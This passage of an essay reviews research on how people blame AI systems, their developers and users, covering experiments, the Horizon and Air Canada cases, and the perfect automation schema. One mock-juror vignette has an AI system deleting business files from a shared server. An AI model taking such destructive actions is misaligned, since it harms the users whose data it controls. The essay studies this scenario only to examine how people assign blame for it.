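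In the second study, 163 people judged an AI system that had, for example, put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. Joo described the AI to some of them as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked hiking and *Star Wars* and had a dog. These participants blamed the AI about 0.7 points more on a seven-point scale than the others did, but they trusted and liked it no less.

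Blame for the company didn't fall in that study, where each party had its own scale, but it did in the third study, with 101 people, where the percentages again had to add up to 100. Even that result depended on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The AI received less blame than the company throughout.

Joo's results don't establish that feelings matter more than planning. The biographies raised perceived agency as well as perceived experience, and perceived experience was measured partly by whether participants thought the AI had a personality. Dawtry and Callan's participants thought robots had almost no feelings, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if people believed robots had them. Feelings may start to matter only once people take seriously the idea that a machine has them.

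### People who reject the question

How much people blame a machine may depend more on who is judging than on the machine. In three studies reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209, 406 and 538 American participants rated blame for an AI system, its developer and its user on scales from 0 to 6. In the first study, a company's AI rejected a woman named Taylor for a programming job. The second closely resembled the triage case: Taylor went to a hospital with nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and the AI classed her as non-critical.

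The researchers varied whether the AI gave no reason, an ordinary reason such as a lack of pre-existing medical conditions, or the discriminatory reason that Taylor was a woman. In the hospital story, she either received medication after an eight-hour wait or had a heart attack and died. The third study added kidney failure and racial discrimination.

An ordinary explanation didn't change how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation raised blame most for the developer and somewhat less for the user. Across the three studies, it had almost no effect on blame for the AI, even though the AI had made the decision and stated the reason. Lima and colleagues suggest that people don't think a machine has the mental capacity to be prejudiced. Taylor's death raised blame for everyone, particularly the hospital, but only slightly for the AI.

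Lima and colleagues also tried to change how autonomous the AI seemed by telling some participants that it had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control participants thought the developer had, so we can learn little from it about whether autonomy affects blame. But it suggests that a sentence about machine learning won't easily change people's ideas about who controls a computer.

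Participants' written reasons revealed a deeper disagreement. Of 993 usable answers, 417 pointed to the machine's role or simply said it was to blame. Another 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine, with comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software". In 443 answers, people mentioned the developer or said the system could only follow its programming, and in 194 they mentioned the user or the need for human oversight. (Some answers fell into more than one group.)

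People whose reasons pointed to the machine gave it about 1.8 points more blame, other things being equal, while those who rejected the idea of blaming it gave it 1.4 points less. A statistical model that included these reasons explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with about 3% without them.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because some of the reasons only repeat the rating. For example, someone who gives the AI six points and writes "the system is to blame" hasn't explained the rating. But people who objected in principle, or who said the system only followed its programming, did give reasons, and they also gave lower ratings. People's views on such questions may matter more than how human-like they find the AI. Among Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors, seeing an AI as human-like was only weakly linked to blaming it.

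Blaming the machine did not let the developer off in Lima's studies. Participants who pointed to the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more.

### When a human-like machine gets less blame

If people blame things that seem to have minds, they should blame a human-like machine more than a mechanical one. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) found that this can depend on the machine's status.

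In one experiment, 31 people played an air traffic control game with an AI teammate that recommended routes. The teammate appeared either as a man in uniform with a recorded voice or as a silent machine. The teammate had one, two or three stars, while the participant always had two. All the teammates made errors at the same rate.

On a seven-point scale, participants blamed the one-star human-like teammate 0.62 points less than the three-star one. The gap grew to 0.92 points in hard missions, where participants also blamed the one-star human-like teammate 0.73 points less than a one-star machine-like teammate.

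Gall and Stanton measured trust by counting accepted recommendations, which strictly speaking measures reliance. Participants were more likely to accept advice from human-like teammates than from machine-like ones, and from low-ranking teammates than from high-ranking ones. The researchers had expected people to defer to rank.

Obligation might explain the results for blame better than mind perception, which can't easily account for them because all three human-like teammates looked much the same. One participant blamed the senior teammates, having "expected more from 3-star agents", and another excused a junior teammate as the "least experienced", although the software behind the senior and junior teammates was equally good. People may apply human rules to a machine because it has a human-like face, including the rule that a junior colleague deserves some patience.

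The evidence for this explanation is very thin. When Gall and Stanton asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, participants gave almost the same answer for every rank, so it isn't clear that the stars meant anything to them. The analysis of trust covered about 8,200 decisions, but these came from only 31 people, and the analysis apparently didn't account for that. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a human face always brings more blame.

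### What people mean when they blame a machine

People blame traffic jams for making them late without thinking the traffic did anything morally wrong. Similarly, a study participant who rates a robot's blame at four out of seven could be making a moral judgment, naming a cause or using a figure of speech.

The causal reading explains why Lima's participants did not hold the sexist reason against the AI. If "blame" means only that the AI produced the outcome, its reason is irrelevant, because Taylor suffered the same harm either way. Some of the written answers, such as "the AI made the judgment", also sound like statements about cause. But the causal reading does not explain the results of the farm story. Jarvis used the same fertiliser in every version, yet participants blamed Jarvis much more when it understood pollution and health. Carro and Lagnado's participants also gave the same AI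 different scores for causality and blame.

Blaming a machine may be a figure of speech. Someone who says "the algorithm is sexist" may mean the company that made it, just as someone who says "the White House lied" means the administration. Lima and colleagues think some participants may have treated the AI and its developer as one. People answering on a rating scale also have no good way to say that a question makes no sense. In a study by Malle, Magar and Scheutz, which Gall and Stanton describe, 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about an AI agent, but only 51% were comfortable blaming an autonomous drone.

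Stuart and Kneer tested whether people are only speaking loosely when they describe robots' minds. They had 513 people read another version of the fertiliser story, in which Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. The participants rated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and could choose "knew" in quotation marks if they thought it didn't really know. They did not resort to the quotation marks for the robot.

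This counts against the figurative reading, but not decisively. In half of the stories, the text included the words "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing with it required no theory about robot minds. The researchers also offered quotation marks only for "knew", not for "blame".

More varied evidence supports the moral reading. Participants in that experiment blamed all three kinds of agent more when the agent knew about the pollution, although they generally blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer also cite van der Woerdt and Haselager, who found that people blamed robots more when they seemed to fail from a lack of effort than from a lack of ability. Similarly, Meier and colleagues found that people assign blame when a norm is violated, whether by a human or a machine.

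People can also react this way face to face. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted the items participants found in a scavenger hunt and refused them a $20 prize. Most participants argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Afterwards, 65% said it was at least partly to blame. They held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine, according to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*.

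Moral judgment therefore seems the best explanation for why many people blame machines, though it doesn't explain every high score. It is a limited kind of moral judgment. People consider what information the machine had, but Lima's results suggest that they give little weight to its reasons, which matter a great deal when people judge one another.

Puzzlingly, Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain diluted it and nobody was hurt. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people become wary of letting the responsible humans escape blame. But the effect was weak, and Kneer and Stuart found no such difference in their other fertiliser experiment. Lima's participants blamed the AI slightly more when the patient died.

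### Can a machine deserve blame?

Even if people sincerely blame machines, they may be wrong to. Many philosophers hold what Lima and colleagues call the property view, that only something with the right properties can deserve blame. Carissa Véliz argues that machines lack moral understanding, and Steve Torrance that they lack the sentience needed to grasp what it means to harm someone. Miranda Fricker thinks the main purpose of blame is to make wrongdoers feel sorry for what they have done. On that account, blaming a machine is pointless if it can't feel sorry.

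On the social view, which Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh defend, blame starts as a reaction to a wrong. People consider questions such as whether the other party is sentient only later, perhaps as grounds for leniency. Blame can also be useful without affecting its target. By blaming the triage software for putting a woman at risk, her family can insist that such treatment is unacceptable, whether or not the software understands.

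The family could make the same point by blaming the hospital or the software company, either of which could respond. So the social view is more convincing as an explanation of why people blame machines than as an argument that machines deserve blame.

People who defend blaming machines can best compare them to companies. A company has no feelings of its own, but people and courts treat companies as blameworthy, and Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed one about as much as they blamed a human. Someone who holds the property view can reply that a company consists of people who can understand the accusation, feel ashamed and change what the company does. When software changes after a failure, it is usually because engineers changed it.

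That reply depends on what machines can do. A machine that could follow an argument about why its decision was wrong, and decide differently next time, might meet the standard that Malle and his co-authors set for a target of blame. To meet Torrance's standard, it would also have to be able to feel.

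## Who benefits when the machine is blamed, and who pays?

Blaming a machine does nothing to the machine, but it matters a great deal to the people around it. If the triage software is blamed in part for the missed heart attack, the nurse, the hospital and the software company may have less to answer for. So people can have a motive to blame a machine whether or not it seems to have a mind. Others have a motive to say that the machine worked and a person was at fault.

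### Blaming the computer to protect oneself

Self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for success and blame something else for failure. A computer should be easy to blame, since it can't argue back. Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass tested this in *Are computers scapegoats?* (1998) by having people work with a computer whose messages sounded either dominant or submissive. Participants blamed the computer less for failure, and gave it more credit for success, when its style resembled their own personality. Moon later found the same pattern in people who had told a computer personal things about themselves. Apparently people are less willing to blame a computer when they feel some connection to it.

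A more recent experiment partly contradicted the idea of self-serving blame. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar had 31 students use a smartphone app to find three hidden treasures as fast as they could. The researchers encouraged the students to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, they randomly told each student that he or she had finished either first or 68th out of 74 players.

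A self-serving bias would lead students to blame the app for a loss and credit themselves for a win. Overall, neither tendency was statistically reliable, although the difference between winners and losers in how much control they claimed for themselves came close. Less sociable students claimed more control when they had won than when they had lost. But they also thought the app had acted less deliberately when they had lost, so they distanced themselves from the failure without blaming the app. More sociable students gave similar answers whether they had won or lost.

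The experiment measured agency rather than blame. Students rated whether "the app deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they had felt in control of the game. A loser who reported little control could be making an excuse or describing a confusing app. Thirty-one people are also very few for comparing sociable winners with unsociable losers. As Jia and colleagues point out, losing a treasure hunt hardly matters, so the students had little to excuse.

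### Handing over a task to avoid punishment

A person can also prepare the excuse in advance, by letting a machine make a decision that might go wrong. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether this works with real money at stake. Their 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. In some sessions the delegate was another participant, and in others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

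Participants could then raise or cut the pay of the person who had made this choice for them by up to four euros. They decided on an amount for every possible case before learning what had happened. The researchers used these changes in pay as a proxy for blame.

Participants in the machine sessions still added an average of 85 cents to a person's pay when that person's own work had failed, and €1.30 when the person had relied on the machine and the machine had failed. In the sessions with human delegates, the corresponding amounts were 73 and 83 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl conclude that a machine can protect people from punishment in a way that a human delegate can't.

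The result does not fully support that conclusion. The benefit of 44 cents after a failure only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers did not directly test whether it was larger than the benefit of using a human delegate. After a success, people who had relied on the machine also received 32 cents more than people who had relied on themselves. That difference was not significant, but it isn't much smaller than 44 cents. Perhaps participants approved of using the algorithm whatever the outcome.

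The participants who chose whether to hand over the task didn't seem to expect any leniency. When the delegate was a machine, 56% handed it over, compared with 46% when the delegate was a person, but the difference was not reliable. The number of puzzles they thought they had got wrong mattered more to their choice.

Managers in another experiment passed up the chance to shift blame to a machine. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to set production for a maker of walking aids. A marketing expert or an AI system recommended a sales forecast that the researchers had deliberately made poor. A manager whose forecast missed actual sales by more than 10% would have to justify the error in writing to the board. Some managers had a "blamable" adviser, meaning they could skip the justification if they left the adviser's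 forecast unchanged.

Managers changed a human expert's forecast by an average of 5.1% when leaving it unchanged would not excuse them from blame, and by only 2.8% when it would. With the AI, the changes were 5.2% and 6.0%, so the same excuse did not make them follow its advice more closely. When they could blame the AI, managers who were comfortable with the idea of dealing with robots were more willing to leave its forecast unchanged than those who were uneasy.

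Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubt that their superiors would accept an algorithm as a scapegoat. That is plausible in a real company, but under this experiment's rules the excuse always worked for both advisers. The difference between the human and the AI also narrowly missed statistical significance. Only 23 managers had a blamable human adviser and 33 had a blamable AI, compared with 87 whose adviser was not blamable. The researchers had removed 82 people for failing comprehension questions, and if more of them came from the blamable groups, the remaining managers may not be comparable. The experiment measured how much managers relied on advice, and nobody in it assigned blame.

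Presenting the machine as a colleague may make it a better scapegoat. According to Success, Emma Wiles and her team gave 1,261 managers, directors and executives 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. The team told some that an unnamed AI tool had produced the documents, others that a human colleague called Alex had, and others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* reports that managers were 16% worse at spotting mistakes by AI agents, and PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports that they were 44% more likely to pass an AI employee's work to someone else for checking.

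Both percentages are relative, so a 44% increase could be from 10% to about 14%, or from 50% to 72%. They also measure how carefully managers checked, not whom they blamed. The link to blame comes from people's accounts of their workplaces. One participant's colleagues had an AI system named Kevin, and would say "Kevin made a mistake" whenever something went wrong. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026) that employees were getting lazier because they felt they could shift accountability to the technology. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if managers were simply unsure how to supervise something called Alex-3 and wanted a second opinion.

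### The person nearest the machine

Blame can also move from the machine to a person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. Ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at night over the Atlantic. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recovered control, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

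Much of the news coverage blamed the pilots, who had made terrible mistakes. But Elish argues that automation helped cause those mistakes. Pilots who let a computer do nearly all the flying get little practice, and then have to take over when conditions are at their worst. The plane's design also made things harder. French investigators found that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, and came back when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose.

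Elish claims that people in this position can take more blame than their control over the system justifies, not that they are innocent. It is hard to say how much more, because nobody can measure control in an emergency and convert it into a fair share of fault. Case studies also can't show how common the pattern is. Participants in the experiment on supervised cars judged the attentive driver harshly, which offers some support for Elish's claim.

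The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a less clear case. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but had not recognised her as a pedestrian about to cross the car's path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

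Vasquez had far more control than the co-pilots did, because looking at the road was the whole job. But a company that pays people to watch a car that nearly always drives itself should know some will stop watching. Federal investigators criticised Uber for not guarding against this.

Feier and colleagues recount that some people in Arizona took their anger out on other self-driving cars and on passengers who had no connection with the crash. They suggest this may be a sign of what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, which arises when a machine causes harm and people want to punish a wrongdoer but can't find a suitable one. People can then turn on whoever is closest, whether or not that person deserves it.

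### When people believe the computer can't be wrong

When a plane crashes, everybody knows that something has gone wrong, but in the British Post Office scandal the machine's failures looked like human dishonesty.

From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, made by the company now known as Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of those branches and had to repay any money missing from their accounts. Bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing when it wasn't. Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters who rang that nobody else was having such problems. Some sub-postmasters used their savings to cover losses that had never happened. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison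 in 2010.

The law made it hard to challenge the computer. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament abolished that rule in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The sub-postmasters couldn't produce that evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held it.

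An example with invented numbers shows how overestimating a computer's reliability leads to false accusations. Suppose that in any month, one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals, and Horizon wrongly reports a loss at one branch in 1,000. Half of the reported losses are then computer errors. An investigator who believes that Horizon makes such an error only once in a million branch-months will be 99.9% sure that each loss is a theft. With 10,000 branches, the investigator will accuse about ten innocent people every month, and the mounting cases may look like a crime wave.

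High expectations of a machine may therefore raise or lower the blame it gets, depending on what people know. Someone who expected more of the machine may be angrier with it when it has obviously failed. But when the cause is in dispute, the same expectation is a reason to think that the machine was right and the person was lying. The experiments on car crashes can't detect this second effect, because participants are told what each driver did.

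The Post Office also had reasons to defend Horizon. Admitting the system was unreliable would have endangered past convictions, the money it had collected and a very large contract. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust, and compared the Post Office's position to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more with a special law in 2024. According to the public inquiry's first report, published in 2025, at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them.

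Taxpayers have paid most of the compensation, which has passed £1 billion. A Fujitsu executive told members of Parliament in 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute.

### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

Sub-postmasters suffered because people refused to blame the machine, but victims can also lose money when people do blame one. An American jury can't assign fault to an AI system, so a juror who thinks the AI was partly at fault has to give the AI's share to somebody else. The obvious candidate is the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the share goes to the user or the victim instead.

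Their experiment with 199 mock jurors was designed to make this movement visible. Each participant judged two of four stories:

- A scam uses a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with kidney problems follows a weight-loss plan that a friend got from an AI system.
- An author's unpublished manuscript leaks after an editor gives it to an AI system.
- An AI system deletes business files from a shared server.

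Participants first learned three simplified legal tests for fault: whether a party had taken reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the party could have foreseen it. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person, took it off the list and asked participants to divide the fault again.

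Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36%) at first gave the AI some fault at least once. Counting each story separately, the AI received some fault in 97 of 389 judgments (25%). The share was nearly 40% for the manuscript and the deleted files, but only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

The researchers wrote the manuscript and file stories so that the company deploying the AI also contributed to the harm. Participants therefore blamed the AI most often in cases where they could also blame a company. They disagreed about how the AI's fault related to the company's. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted files and the company none, saying the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could only do what the company's settings allowed.

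Three participants each assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Once the AI is off the list, its 15% has to be reassigned to one or more of the other three.

If the deployer takes on all of the machine's 15%, the deployer's share rises from 40% to 55% and the others stay the same. If the 15% is spread proportionally, each remaining share is divided by 0.85, so the victim's rises from 10% to 11.8%, the deployer's from 40% to 47.1% and the user's from 35% to 41.2%.

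One of the three participants gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, and another spread it proportionally. The third changed the division to 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. Removing the AI had made the deployer look better to this participant, although the deployer's behaviour had not changed.

The table applies these divisions to an injury worth $100,000. It assumes that the victim's share of the blame reduces the compensation and that each defendant pays only for its share. Many American states have similar rules.

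| What happens to the AI's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User | Victim receives | Victim receives if the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer absorbs it | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| All three share it proportionally | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| The third participant's answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The amount of blame that leaked in the third participant's answer depends on the starting point. Compared with the deployer absorbing everything, the victim's share of the blame rose by 15 percentage points and the user's by 10, so 25 points leaked. Compared with proportional sharing, the victim's share rose by about 13 points and the user's by about 4, so about 17 leaked.

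The same choice explains why Nguyen and colleagues report two very different totals. When they counted every case in which the victim's or the user's share rose noticeably, they found leakage in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. That count includes even the participant who shared the AI's 15% proportionally, because the victim's share rose from 10% to 12%. When they counted only increases beyond proportional sharing, they found leakage in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. They had to exclude two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up. About 45 judgments count as leakage on the first measure but not on the second.

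The better figure depends on whether an AI system is legally more like an employee or a defendant who can't pay. An employer is normally liable for an employee's entire share. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for 64%. If an AI system is like an employee, the deployer should be liable for its share, and 73% is the right figure. Courts usually take a different approach when a defendant can't pay. In a California case, the court divided that defendant's share between the other two in proportion to their fault, which raised their shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. If an AI system is more like that defendant, 27% is the better figure.

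Comparing the AI to an employee seems more apt than comparing it to a bankrupt defendant, because a deployer chooses to put the AI system to work and profits from it, while a bankrupt defendant is an independent party whose absence is nobody's fault. But this is an argument about what the law should be, and jurors who divide the AI's share of the fault proportionally aren't making an arithmetic mistake.

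Some of the shift in blame may also be noise. Every participant repeated the task without the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers change when they just answer twice. Participants also worked alone, while real jurors have to persuade one another. And because real jurors never see the AI on the form, they may never consciously give it a share of blame that then has to be reassigned.

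Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability as a partial remedy. Under this rule, a victim can collect all the compensation from any defendant who is at fault, and that defendant has to recover the other defendants' shares from them. In the last row of the table, if the user had no money, the victim could then collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000. The rule would not restore the $15,000 that the victim lost when the third participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25%.

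One objection to such a rule is that jurors who know about it might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The researchers tested this in a last round, in which participants learned how the law turns fault into money and watched a calculator update as they typed. Only 10 of 258 judgments changed enough to cross a threshold that could greatly alter who paid, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only about rules without such thresholds. Some of these changes landed exactly on the threshold. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, the level that made the deployer liable for the whole compensation, and justified it by assuming something that wasn't in the story. However, the participants had no real victim in front of them, and sympathy might make a real jury more likely to invent fault.

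### The company behind the machine

Customers seem readier than these mock jurors to hold the company responsible. In *Who gets the blame for service failures?* (2020), Leo and Huh found that people considered a robot less responsible than a human employee for the same poor service, because they thought it had less control. Participants held the firm more responsible when the robot provided the service. The taxi company in the crash experiments also received much more blame when its car drove itself.

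Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (2020) also found that customers shifted responsibility from the robot to the firm. Participants expected an employee to do better next time but expected little improvement from a robot. A firm that replaces staff with robots may therefore get more of the blame for a failure and find it harder to convince customers that the failure was a one-off. Neither paper measured whether trust in the firm fell as a result.

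Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline didn't give the reduction after a trip, and it refused to refund the difference.

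Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also, in effect, blamed Moffatt, arguing that the correct policy could have been found through a link in the chatbot's answer.

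The tribunal accepted neither. In February 2024, it ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was an easy one, with a single company and no user between the chatbot and the customer. Still, the tribunal assigned the machine's share of the blame to its deployer, which the mock jurors often failed to do.

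Inside companies, people agree much less about who is to blame. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that workers blame leaders and safety teams, rather than ordinary employees, when unreviewed AI-written safety documents lead to an injury. But workers have an interest in blaming someone else. In a survey by Asana, which sells work-management software, 20% of workers blamed the end user when an AI agent failed and 18% blamed the IT team, Startups Magazine reports. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found that blame falls on the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board, depending on the study.

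In October 2026, the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective published their fourth annual survey of AI in large American companies, the *2026 AI Adoption Report* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026). In *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, Bramwell (2026) reports that managers, too, say it is unclear who should be held responsible when things go wrong as companies give AI systems more autonomy. The managers are giving opinions about failures in general, and they may become more certain once a particular failure has cost their department money.

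Other survey results suggest where disputes could start. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that 67% of the 1,416 respondents use AI agents for tasks or workflows, but only 17% let them act autonomously. In most of these companies, an employee is probably still checking or approving what the agent does, and is the easiest person to blame when it fails. Among leaders, 78% believe employees receive adequate AI training, but only 56% of junior and mid-level employees agree. A manager who thinks an employee was trained to catch an error will probably be less forgiving than the employee thinks is fair.

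## Do people expect machines to be nearly perfect?

The Post Office's investigators treated computer errors as very rare. Human factors researchers call this kind of belief the perfect automation schema. A schema is a set of assumptions that people bring to a new situation, and this one has two parts. The first is high expectations, the belief that machines perform almost without error. The second is all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or is broken, so a single mistake means it is broken.

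Some people clearly think this way. It is much less clear that most people do, although researchers have often written as if they did.

### Where the idea came from

In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, which describes three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at photographs of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. They could get help from an aid, either a machine or another person. When asked to predict the aid's errors before using it, the students expected the machine to do better than the person.

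The students' behaviour didn't match their predictions. They were more likely to neglect a useful automated aid than a useful human one. To explain this, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that the students had started out assuming that automation is nearly perfect. They would expect mistakes from a person, but a machine's mistake would violate that assumption, so it would stand out and do a lot of damage to trust.

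The schema therefore began as an explanation for a puzzling result, and nobody had yet measured it. The predictions alone don't establish it either. A nurse who expects a colleague to misjudge 100 patients in every 1,000, and the triage software to misjudge 60, thinks the software is better than her colleague but still far from perfect.

Later writers have often dropped this distinction. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) states that people who know nothing about how a system performs commonly assume it is perfect. It gives the example of early ChatGPT users, who trusted answers that turned out to contain invented references. But people accept information without checking it for many reasons, such as laziness or a deadline, and those users may never have thought about how often the chatbot was wrong.

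### Measuring the two beliefs

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Huber, Lee and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire to measure the schema, 13 years after Dzindolet's experiments. The questionnaire has one set of statements about high expectations and another about all-or-none thinking. In two studies, participants filled it in, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted the aids.

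Participants who scored high on one of the two beliefs didn't reliably score high on the other, and only all-or-none thinking went with a larger fall in trust after an aid's errors. Huber and colleagues suggested that the two might be separate ideas, with all-or-none thinking the better measure of the schema. This is awkward for a theory named after perfection, because the people who lost the most trust were not especially likely to have expected a flawless machine.

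Someone could expect a machine to be nearly perfect without believing that a single mistake means it is broken, or believe the second without expecting the first. A nurse might expect the triage tool to be right 99% of the time and treat a mistake as part of the other 1%. Her colleague might have no particular expectations of the tool but conclude from one absurd recommendation that it has broken down. The colleague's reasoning works well for a pocket calculator, since one that gets a simple sum wrong is broken. It works badly for software that makes predictions from incomplete information, because such software will make some mistakes even when it works as designed.

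Stephanie Merritt, who helped write the questionnaire, used it again in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), a study of people's tendency to stop monitoring automation. She and her colleagues gave it to 475 online workers, who rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement about expectations was "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." One about all-or-none thinking was "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

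People scored an average of 2.65 on high expectations and 2.70 on all-or-none thinking, so they leaned slightly towards disagreeing with both. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, only about one person in 40 averaged 4 ("agree") or more on high expectations, and about one in 25 on all-or-none thinking. The same people averaged 3.92 on a scale of general willingness to trust machines. Apparently most of them trusted machines without believing that machines are always right.

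This is the most direct evidence on how common the schema is, and it suggests that few people hold it in a strong form. But the statements are worded so extremely that the brother in the hospital example, who thought the triage tool was right 999 times in 1,000, could reasonably disagree that it can "always" be counted on, despite his large expectation gap. Asking people to predict a number of errors can reveal that gap in a way that a scale from 1 to 5 can't.

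The questionnaire also had measurement problems. Internal consistency is how closely answers to statements about the same belief agree. It usually runs from 0 to 1, and researchers generally want at least 0.7. Merritt and colleagues obtained 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none thinking, even after dropping the statements with reversed wording, which had also worked badly in 2015. The estimated correlation between the two beliefs was 0.60, much higher than the 0.05 and 0.38 in the original studies, so it isn't settled how separate they are.

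In 2022, Gibson, Capiola and colleagues published a revised questionnaire with better internal consistency. It was about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy participants thought a system was, whether they intended to rely on it, and whether they endorsed using it.

The similar results are only weak evidence of how important the schema is, or of whether poor measurement had been hiding a powerful effect. A more consistent questionnaire should improve predictions only a little. In the standard formula, random error in a questionnaire multiplies its correlation with other things by the square root of its consistency. Raising consistency from 0.64 to 0.85, for example, would raise a correlation of 0.30 to only about 0.35. A study would need a great many participants to detect such a small improvement.

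### Pilots and high expectations

Lyons and Guznov also used the two-part measure but found nearly the opposite of the 2015 result. In their first two studies, participants worked with a robot in a simulator. The third was a survey of F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. In all three studies, people with higher expectations of automation trusted the system more, while all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust.

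The two sets of results can both be right, because they concern different outcomes. Lyons and Guznov looked at how much people trusted a system, while Huber and colleagues found their effect in how much trust fell after errors. A pilot can trust the collision system strongly because he thinks automation is generally excellent, and still forgive it for intervening unnecessarily.

The link between expectations and trust is also less informative than it sounds. A person who believes automated systems make accurate decisions will naturally tend to trust one. Gibson and colleagues note that high expectations may be closer to a general tendency to trust machines than to a specific expectation of perfection. In Merritt's study, high expectations correlated moderately with that tendency (0.35), while all-or-none thinking was unrelated to it. The pilots' beliefs may also have come from the system,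 since a pilot who thinks it has saved lives has good reason to think well of automation.

High expectations can still affect behaviour before anything goes wrong. Merritt and colleagues asked participants how often they would check on an automated system if they were very busy, for instance while riding in a self-driving car. Those with higher expectations said they would check less often. Their answers were about imagined situations, but they suggest a risk that people will rely too much on machines, which is a different problem from overreacting when machines fail.

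### An expert, a machine and a novice

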